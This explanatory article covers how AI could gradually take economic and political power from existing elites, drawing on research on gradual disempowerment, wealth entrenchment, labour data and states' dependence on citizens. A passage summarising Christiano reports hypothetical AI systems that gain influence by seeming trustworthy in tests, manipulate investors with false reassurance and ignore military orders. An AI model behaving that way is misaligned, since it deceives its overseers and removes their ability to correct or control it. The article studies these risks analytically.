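# How AI could gradually take economic and political power from existing elites

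## What would it mean for AI to take power from elites?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could take power from elites by doing the work of the people elites now depend on, or by making decisions that elites now make themselves. Elites are the small groups whose decisions steer large companies, economies or states, including major owners, executives, senior officials and rulers. Much of the debate about AI and power concerns power concentration, in which a very small group of humans gains control over most political and economic decisions, but existing elites could also lose power. They might keep their position permanently, a new group of people might replace them, or AI systems might end up controlling everyone.

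The shift of power from elites to AI would be gradual if it happened without a coup or a machine revolt. For example, a company might automate a department, a ministry might let software draft its rules, and an investor might follow an AI adviser's recommendations. Each choice would look sensible at the time.

Elites might lose power to AI while keeping all their legal rights. They would still have formal control, meaning the legal right to decide, but not effective control, meaning the ability to change what happens. For example, a majority shareholder who can dismiss the board has formal control of a company. If she cannot follow what the company does, and every adviser she could ask relies on the same AI, she may have almost no effective control.

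Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want; a misaligned system pursues something else. As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems complete well-defined software and research tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still set priorities and often have to step in on longer tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the newest systems count as AGI.

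### What elite power rests on

Owners and rulers get things done through other people, and those people can refuse. Workers can strike or resign, and customers can take their money elsewhere. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run it, and soldiers and police to defend it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) stresses how much of this help is voluntary. Even tax collection relies mostly on people complying without force. Soldiers can ignore orders or stand by while others overthrow the government, so a ruler has to be careful not to alienate them or the part of the population they come from. Even totalitarian states need human agents. The paper also draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that states' reliance on their people pushed them towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to pay for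 schools and extend political rights.

AI that could do these jobs would give ordinary people less power over their rulers. It would also change what rulers depend on. A president with automated police would not need officers' goodwill, but would depend on the software following orders and on whoever maintains it.

National accounts give a rough measure of the economic part of this dependence. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and other assets that earn income. For the United States, Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and consumer spending at about 70%. In their view, the economy serves people reasonably well because people do most of the producing and buying. The two figures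 are linked, since most households can spend only because someone in them earns.

The figure for consumer spending is close to the official one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024), puts the share between 67.7% and 68.1% for each quarter from early 2023 to early 2024. The share can change quickly when a government has other priorities. It fell from 71.9% in 1939 to 62.7% in 1941, as the United States rearmed, according to the bureau's annual table, *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, about 6% more than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation, according to the bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). That figure is a level, not a share of GDP, but there is no sign in it that households are dropping out as buyers.

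The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. It put the share at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. For the third quarter, The Tribune reported 53.0%, again a record low, in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards, because its index of the same series, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell by about 0.7% from the second quarter to the third.

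These figures cover businesses outside farming and exclude government, so the gap between 53% and Kulveit and colleagues' 60% does not show a decline. A different measure compares workers' pay and benefits with gross domestic income, the economy's total income. Using Commerce Department data, Main Street Independent reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers.

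In the business series, the labour share fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, as first published, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. This fits poorly with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the labour share has stayed "remarkably stable" for over a century. But the fall is weak evidence about AI, because the bureau's index implies a share of roughly 56.5% in 2017, so most of the fall came before today's AI systems existed. In August 2026, GDN Online listed weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Good wages would also be weak evidence that AI will not harm workers, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow in the first period of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

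### Three outcomes for one company

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in improving the human race, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Then an algorithm takes over the design of the batteries, robots build them and a program runs the business. Each step makes sense as a way to increase profit. To extend the example, suppose one family owns most of the shares. The family's future would then depend on who can direct the machines.

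Entrenchment is the outcome in which the people who hold wealth or office when AI arrives keep it indefinitely. Their AI systems do what these people want, and do not strike or leave to found a competitor. Rich families have sometimes lost their money through a foolish heir or a dishonest manager, and capable, well-aligned AI could guard against both.

Replacement means that a new human elite takes the place of an older one. In this case, the family owns the factory but rents the AI. The supplier raises its price every year, learns the battery business from the work its systems do, and eventually opens its own plant and buys the old one cheaply. The family has lost its power to the owners of an AI company, but humans still decide what the factory is for.

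In displacement by AI, AI systems decide how resources and force are used, and no group of humans does. Alexander's story reaches this point when an investment fund controlled by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials from place to place. The family might still own some shares, collect dividends and vote, but it would have no influence over what the company made or for whom.

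One outcome can lead to another. The family might be entrenched for thirty years, then lose the firm to its AI supplier, whose owners might in turn delegate their own decisions until they have as little power as the family. The early years could make the later losses more likely, since a family that has dismissed its human managers has nobody left to run the factory if the software stops following instructions. Displacement could come through a handover, a deliberate decision to let AI systems hold authority that humans could have kept, or it could happen without anyone choosing it. Either way, loss of control begins when humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that run important parts of society.

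### From the ascended economy to gradual disempowerment

Alexander had doubts about his own story. He reasoned that people founded the first companies to sell to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain should end in some human demand. He likewise expected humans to remain the "stockholders of last resort". He thought a loop with no human customer would arise only by accident, because nobody would have a reason to finance it. In his example, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade forever. He worried more that companies would gradually drift from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a shopper, each slightly off from what the layer below it wants, the hundredth could end up far from anything a person asked for. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive too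 suddenly for this kind of economy to develop around it.

If Alexander is right about owners, an automated economy still pays somebody, but the people it pays may not be able to direct it. Paul Christiano describes such a scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error makes AI good at goals that people can measure quickly, and much less good at the harder goals behind them. For example, AI might increase someone's wealth on paper without increasing their effective control over resources. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to affect the world, while advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. Well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because for a while everyone really would be getting richer.

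The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because doing so is a good way to gain influence, and a test for trustworthy behaviour would reward it for seeming trustworthy. Eventually, a military leader might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

In a reply to Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow phase would last. He thought that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do this would lose nearly everything. He could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. Christiano had already acknowledged that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. He added that in his median outcome, people solve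 the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano's concern starts with developers failing to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that succeeding at this would not be enough. Their thesis, gradual disempowerment, is that humans could lose influence step by step even if no AI system plans a takeover and each system meets the goals it has been set. They also presented the argument in a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They extend the word "alignment" to whole societies, so that an economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They do not claim that present societies are just. The argument has six claims, paraphrased below.

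1. Economies, governments and other large systems respond to what people do, and on the whole they give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought in order to run at all.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
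4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich through automation can use the money to shape the laws on automation.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

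The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that people can easily miss how much depends on human participation, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could push elites to hand control to AI. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that give it up, and the same among states. An executive might see where this was leading and still feel compelled to give up oversight.

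They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people prosper but have less control over society. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet households live well on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income. Elections continue, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Growth figures would be excellent throughout, which could hide this loss of control.

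Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot meet their basic needs, even in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might also stop making the things people need to live, because human customers would have too small a share of the money to be worth supplying. Entertainment could stay cheap and plentiful even as people went without necessities.

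Elites would lose more than anyone else from relative disempowerment, since most employees never controlled much of the economy. A large fortune would protect its owner from absolute disempowerment for longer than a worker's savings could, as long as the courts and police, human or automated, still enforced the owner's claim to it.

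## Would AI make today's distribution of wealth permanent?

AI could make today's distribution of wealth permanent if people could get richer only from property they already owned. At present, a person without property can work, save part of their pay and perhaps start a company that overtakes an older one. If AI did all of that work more cheaply, income would go to whoever owned the machines. Owners who earned the same return and saved the same fraction of it would then keep the same shares of total wealth for as long as property rights held. This argument depends on machines replacing human labour almost completely, and on what owners, heirs and governments do with the money.

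### How starting shares could persist

Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* on the blog No Set Gauge. In his account, AI takes over all labour, including founding and running companies, so no one can move up by getting a job or starting a company. Everyone can also get about equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. The economy may grow spectacularly, but people stay as rich or poor relative to each other as they were when human work stopped paying.

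Thomas Piketty claims that because rich people save more and earn better returns, inequality tends to grow through the generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines and workers have needed each other. If owners accumulate hammers but there are only so many people to swing them, each hammer earns less and the people earn more.

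Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. When σ is constant, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose owners receive 40% of income and capital per worker then doubles. Their share falls to 25% if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 49% if σ is 2.

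Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robotics to change this, because once robots can do the workers' part of the job, a shortage of workers would no longer limit what capital can produce. Adding capital would then no longer raise wages enough to offset the growth in owners' income.

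Past fortunes also gave their owners little control over later wealth, because production depended so much on people. A rich family in 1800 could not own the engineers of 1900, who were free to sell their skills to someone else. But whoever pays for a machine can usually own what it makes, including any new machines.

Money is also a poor substitute for talent at present. An investor who knows nothing about rockets will struggle to tell a good rocket engineer from one who merely sounds competent, and the best engineers may prefer to work for themselves. But a company could run as many copies of an AI engineer as its computers allowed. An heir with little talent could therefore hire as much ability as a brilliant founder, and a founder with no money would lose her only advantage, which was her talent.

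New companies are a large source of turnover among the rich. Trammell and Patel point out that much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, largely by taking customers from older ones. Founders and early employees get a good part of the gains, which stops the biggest past investors from taking everything. That turnover would end if the entrepreneurs were software that people owned and could leave to their children.

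The distribution of wealth and income that AI might preserve is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Of the publicly traded shares held by American households, the richest 1% own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. Many of the others have most of their savings in a house, which would do little to help build or run a robot factory.

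### A worked example

Suppose A owns 90 units of wealth and B owns 10, and both earn 20% a year. If they save the same fraction of their returns, B will always own 10% of the total. If A saves 90% of the return and B saves 50%, A's wealth grows by 18% a year and B's by 10%. After 20 years, A has about 2,465 units and B has about 67. B is almost seven times as rich as before, but B's share has fallen to about 2.7%.

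B can save a smaller fraction than A without being extravagant. In the first year, A spends 1.8 units and B spends 1, so A lives better than B despite saving a much larger fraction. The table compares this case with three others.

| What A and B do for 20 years | B's share at the end |
|---|---|
| Both save all of a 20% return | 10% |
| A saves 90% of a 20% return, B saves 50% | 2.7% |
| Both save everything, but A earns 22% and B earns 20% | 7.4% |
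| Both save all of a 20% return, and B also saves 2 units of wages each year | 18% |

The last row shows what people would lose if work stopped paying. A modest wage nearly doubles B's share. The same wage matters less when returns on capital are high. Saving 2 units every year forever is worth as much as starting with 10 more units of capital at a 20% return, or 40 more at a 5% return. B's share would eventually approach 18% at the higher return and 36% at the lower one. Unless wages also rose quickly, a boom in returns could therefore make it harder for workers to catch up even before their wages fell.

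In Alexander's version, shares of wealth would freeze. Trammell and Patel expect them to keep diverging, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. Some of the fastest-growing companies, for example, take money only from large private investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel connect this rise to the growing importance of proprietary technology, which small investors have trouble valuing. They acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap by making such companies cheaper to value or by pooling small savings.

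If Trammell and Patel are right, many of today's rich families would also fall behind. Even if no outsider could become rich, most rich families could lose their place to the few that saved almost everything and took a suitable amount of risk. Investors can work out that amount with the Kelly rule, which gives the share of wealth to stake on each bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. For example, someone who can bet repeatedly at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning, should stake 20% of their wealth each time. Someone who stakes everything each time has a higher average result, because of a tiny chance of an enormous win, but will almost certainly go bust.

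### What could break up a fortune

Large families have often broken up large fortunes. Alexander gives the example of a tycoon with four children who each have four children, which leaves each grandchild with a sixteenth of the fortune. He notes that this shrinks fortunes less when returns are high. At 20% a year, with everything saved, each child's quarter would grow back to the size of the parent's whole fortune in less than eight years. But other fortunes would have grown just as much, so each child would still have only a quarter of the parent's share of the world's wealth.

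Dividing fortunes among heirs would therefore still reduce the power of any one person, but not reliably, because some owners would have one child or none, or would live indefinitely. Trammell and Patel also expect families to guard more carefully against heirs spending the inheritance. Today, an heir who loses a fortune can get a job. If wages disappeared, the loss would be permanent, so parents would have more reason to use trusts that pay out slowly.

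Owners could also give their money away. Giving it to a charitable foundation would take it out of the family's hands, but might not spread the wealth very widely. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If returns were 20%, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by about 15% a year, and its trustees would control the money. To change the distribution of wealth, donors would have to give people assets of their own.

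A universal basic income would not bring ordinary people near the top of the wealth distribution, even if they invested it. Alexander imagines a payment of $50,000 a year at a time when investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of the payment would have $25 million a year later, but someone who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion. A neighbour who spent the whole payment would have only the next $50,000. Saving the payments would therefore create large new differences among ordinary people, and between early savers and everyone born later.

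Another objection is that "capital" is too broad a category. If labour stopped being scarce, something else would limit production, perhaps chips, electricity or rare minerals, and whoever owned it would get the profits. Alexander points out that the computing revolution didn't enrich IBM, nor did the internet enrich Yahoo. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about railways, whose builders and owners benefited much less than the people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

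Many of today's wealthy might fail to invest in the new kinds of capital, which is a good reason to doubt that today's ranking of fortunes would survive. Such a reshuffling would offer much less to people who own nothing, because chip factories and power stations are capital too. Poor countries with the right minerals could gain, but Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of world income at around 5%, and foreigners own much of the developing world's resources.

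Some of Alexander's other doubts are more exotic. AI might kill everyone, or a benevolent superintelligence might gradually level out people's wealth. He is not optimistic about the second possibility, because AI companies and governments would each prefer an AI that obeyed them. He also points out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so rich people who wanted to settle space would need to attract poorer people or create new ones. Settlers might live comfortably and never meet the owner of their planet, which would make the inequality easier to live with but wouldn't change who owned the planet.

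### Taxing capital

Alexander thinks government intervention is fairly likely. Voters who reject a wealth tax today because they think growth depends on rewarding investors might support taxing immortal owners who do no work. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But the tax requires a state that voters still control and that can collect from the owners.

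In the worked example, a small tax could keep B's share of wealth from shrinking. If the government takes 1.33 units of A's first-year return of 18 and gives them to B, A has 16.67 units of income and saves 90% of it, which is 15 units. B has 3.33 units and saves half, which is 1.67. Both fortunes grow by 16.7%, so B keeps 10% of the total. The tax is only about 7.4% of A's return, or 1.5% of A's wealth, because A has so much more than B that a small part of A's income is large relative to B's. To raise B's share, the government would need a higher rate.

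The calculation assumes that A stays and pays the tax. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make it easier for capital to leave. Machines wear out, so an investor can move a business by building the replacement machines somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and starts putting all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, and within a year if returns are 100%. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. For these reasons, they think a tax steep enough to contain inequality would need international agreement, and they are not confident that governments could reach one.

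Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that even a worldwide tax might hurt workers, because owners can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. For example, if savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half, they will fund only machines that earn at least 8% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, so workers produce less and wages fall. Albrecht adds that this effect is larger when machines can easily replace people, which is when Trammell and Patel want the tax.

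His objection matters most while people still live on their wages. Once wages are a small part of most people's income, a payment funded by the tax could easily be worth more to them than the wages the tax costs them. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

Governments could tax spending instead. In a simple version of Trammell and Patel's model, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would give people an income, but the same few people would still own the machines. That might be enough for someone who worries about poverty, but it would do little about the power that comes with ownership. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to redistribute capital itself, particularly through taxes on large inheritances and grants to people who inherit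 little. A state strong enough to redistribute capital could also seize private fortunes for its rulers.

The timing of redistribution could matter as much as its form. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a blogger's review of Trammell and Patel's essay, criticizes the essay mainly for skipping the transition. It argues that people would see their position getting worse over many years and would vote for redistribution, or revolt, before owners had robot armies to protect them. But angry voters could spend those years supporting leaders who redistributed very little.

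### Would human work lose its value?

Albrecht also doubts that owners would ever receive all income. He finds a rise in their share plausible, but a rise to nearly 100% needs much stronger assumptions. In the earlier example with σ at 2, owners started with 40% of income, and capital per worker would have to increase a hundredfold for their share to reach 87%.

Investors would pay for that much capital only if each additional machine's annual return covered the value it lost during the year and left enough to persuade someone to save. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware comes out, and that savers might want another 3%. The next machine would then have to return more than 33% a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that level, investors would stop expanding the stock of machines, and owners might end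 up with 70% or 80% of income.

Rapid progress in AI helps existing owners of capital by making machines better at replacing people, but it also hurts them by making last year's machines obsolete. Robots that could build more robots cheaply might meet Albrecht's condition, but nobody knows whether they would do so indefinitely, since land or energy could run short. If owners received 80% of income and workers 20%, society would be very unequal, but some people could still save from their wages and buy a share of the capital.

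Albrecht also describes a more direct route, but overstates it by saying that labour becomes worthless, however few machines there are, if machines and people are perfect substitutes. If a worker can do half as much as a robot, an employer should be willing to pay her half of what the robot costs to rent. Her pay would fall only if robots became cheaper to rent, even as robots multiplied and her share of total income shrank towards zero. Trammell and Patel themselves say that wages could be very high in a fully automated economy, so workers could live comfortably with almost no economic weight.

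Other critics expect people to keep an advantage in some kinds of work. According to the review mentioned above, Noah Smith argues that energy and computing power will always be limited, so even if AI were better at everything, its owners would use it for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people. This principle, comparative advantage, implies that people would have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If the land and energy that support a person could support machines that produce more, the owners of that land and energy could earn more by using them for machines.

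According to the same review, Ben Thompson thinks people will keep preferring humans for some jobs, such as podcasting. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation does not require every such job to disappear, only that customers find the machine-made version a close enough substitute that they don't shift their spending towards the human one as machine-made goods become cheap. If customers did shift their spending, labour's share of income could even rise. The disagreement is partly about taste, and today's habits are a weak guide to what people would buy if they were much richer and the alternatives were much better.

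### What employment data show so far

If AI were already making human work less valuable, the change might appear first among young workers, who have little experience. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same group of firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

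From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no similar gap among experienced workers.

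Firms reduced these jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable change in base pay.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some differences between more and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher rates are a poor explanation for it.

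Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis in the US government's monthly Current Population Survey. They compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for previous summers since 2022 (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). Including graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added almost two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

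Both findings can be true. If a graduate cannot get a programming job and becomes a shop manager instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. That graduate may still earn and save less, so low unemployment does not prove that young people still have the same chance of building wealth.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects that firms are reluctant to hire beginners for jobs done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they account for remote work. However, Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which the link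 between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because many desk jobs that can be done remotely are also exposed to AI.

Government payroll records show a similar fall but do not establish its cause. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the state-industry combinations most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

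Pay data are evidence against the idea that all human work is losing value. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that in occupations more exposed to AI, real hourly earnings rose by about 2.6% for graduates and 3.1% for people aged 30 to 49. The number of workers under 30 and the number without degrees fell in those occupations. Earnings may have risen only because employers kept their better-paid workers, but the pattern fits AI helping experienced workers better than it fits AI replacing everyone.

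Employers seem to make the same distinction when they plan ahead. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 and asked them to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. Some were told that the work was standardised, and others that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, especially beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced staff.

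The loss of entry-level jobs could help entrench today's distribution of wealth even if total employment held up. People with no inheritance usually start building wealth through their first jobs, where they also learn the skills that protect experienced workers. The evidence so far is consistent with AI making this start harder, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that labour is about to become worthless.

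### How long the change might take

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish what an AI system can do from how quickly organisations learn to use it. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and work routines around it. On this view, an AI system that passes a difficult test may have little effect on wages for years.

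AI has so far spread quickly as a tool and more slowly as a replacement for staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it. In the German survey, 67% of respondents used AI at least several times a week, but their firms used an average of only 2.2 of the six kinds of application the survey listed. A manager may draft emails with AI every day while people still do nearly all the department's work.

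Slow adoption would delay entrenchment without ruling it out. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was just after 2100. The survey predates much of the recent progress. A transition of several decades would give workers time to buy shares in companies with their wages, which matters because 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. It would also give governments time to tax or distribute capital.

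## Would rulers still need the people they rule?

Rulers would need their people much less if AI generated the state's revenue, ran its offices and kept order. Governments have had selfish reasons to look after people, because people pay taxes, work for the state and can revolt. Without those reasons, a government might have little interest in redistributing capital, or even in keeping schools open. People in many countries would still have votes and courts. The experience of oil states suggests that votes and courts can protect people, but no oil state has been able to replace its soldiers and officials with machines.

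### How dependence has limited rulers

A king who wanted money for a war had to get it from people who could hide it or refuse to pay. Tilly and other historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of such attempts to raise taxes (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, who found that harsh taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

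Technology has changed how much rulers depend on ordinary soldiers before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Automated weapons could concentrate power again, as bronze did, if a few people owned most of them.

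Officials limit rulers less openly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply laws. A tax inspector can go easy on a struggling shop, for example, and a clerk can be slow to find the file of someone the government wants to arrest. An autocrat who needs capable people may also end up giving them more power. According to Kulveit and colleagues, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

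Finally, people can revolt. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) traces the welfare state to this threat. The industrial revolution destroyed older ways of living, socialists threatened revolution, and the advanced economies responded with pensions, unemployment insurance and public education and healthcare. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote similarly. An angry crowd has little reason to believe a ruler who promises it money, since the ruler can stop paying once the crowd goes home, but the right to vote is harder to take back.

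### When it pays a ruler to concede

A ruler who cares only about keeping power can treat a concession as a kind of insurance. Let p be the chance that unrest succeeds if the ruler refuses to concede, L the loss that successful unrest would cause the ruler, and C the cost of conceding. The ruler concedes when

p × L > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before automation unrest has a 20% chance of success, and that the ruler would lose 50 units if it succeeded. The expected loss is 10, so conceding 6 to prevent the unrest is worthwhile. Automated policing might then cut the chance of success to 5%, and the loss might fall to 30 because machines would keep working through a general strike. The expected loss is now only 1.5, so the ruler refuses to make the concession. The lower chance of success matters more in this example, since it alone would reduce the expected loss to 2.5, while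 the smaller loss alone would reduce it to 6.

| Case | Chance of success (p) | Loss (L) | Expected loss | Concede at a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.20 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the chance falls | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | No |
| Only the loss falls | 0.20 | 30 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | No |

In this example, better policing alone is enough to end the concessions, while strike-proof production alone only makes the ruler indifferent between keeping and ending them.

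A ruler could also have more to lose if the state became much richer. Suppose AI makes the automated state ten times richer, so L is 300 and the expected loss is 15. If people want a decent standard of living that still costs 6, the ruler will pay for it. If they want a real share of power, the cost might also have grown tenfold, to 60, and the ruler would then refuse. Growth could therefore make rulers more willing to spend money on people but no more willing to share power with them.

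Rulers can also spend money on repression. In the original case, with a loss of 50 and a 20% chance of successful unrest, suppose the ruler can spend 3 units on surveillance that cuts the chance to 5%. The total cost is then 5.5 (3 plus an expected loss of 2.5), which is less than the cost of conceding. If the surveillance cost 4 units, the total would be 6.5 and the ruler would concede. A small fall in the price of surveillance could therefore change the ruler's decision, even if people are just as angry as before.

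The inequality assumes that a concession removes the danger completely. If people would still have a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler afterwards, the concession saves the ruler only 5 units, so it is no longer worth giving up 6. The inequality also leaves out time. A ruler who expects automation to weaken the threat within a few years has a reason to offer temporary payments and wait, while people have a reason to ask early for things that would be hard to take away.

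### How AI could remove each dependence

The intelligence curse is the claim that states and companies that depend on AI for income will neglect people, as some oil states neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. If nearly all a government's revenue came from AI companies, a new school would be a cost with no return. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to pay for them.

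Taxes from companies are still a small part of most rich countries' revenue. According to Drago and Laine, they made up 11.5% in 2022 for the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when company taxes provide a share of rich countries' revenue closer to these. But revenue is an imperfect warning sign, because Norway treats its citizens very well despite relying on oil. Company taxes can also depend on people, as long as the companies employ workers and sell to households.

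Paying people an income from AI profits would replace their lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues note that the government would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes. A worker who criticises the government today can usually keep her job or find another. If the government supplied her entire income, she would have to consider whether criticising it could stop her payments.

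Police and soldiers would be harder to replace than tax revenue, but replacing them would matter more, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make surveillance more accurate, so a government could find and stop a protest movement before it grew. They think rulers would also be tempted to replace officials with AI. An AI system that worked as intended would not take bribes, build its own following or object on grounds of conscience. The public would benefit from honest administration but would lose officials who might quietly delay orders they thought were wrong.

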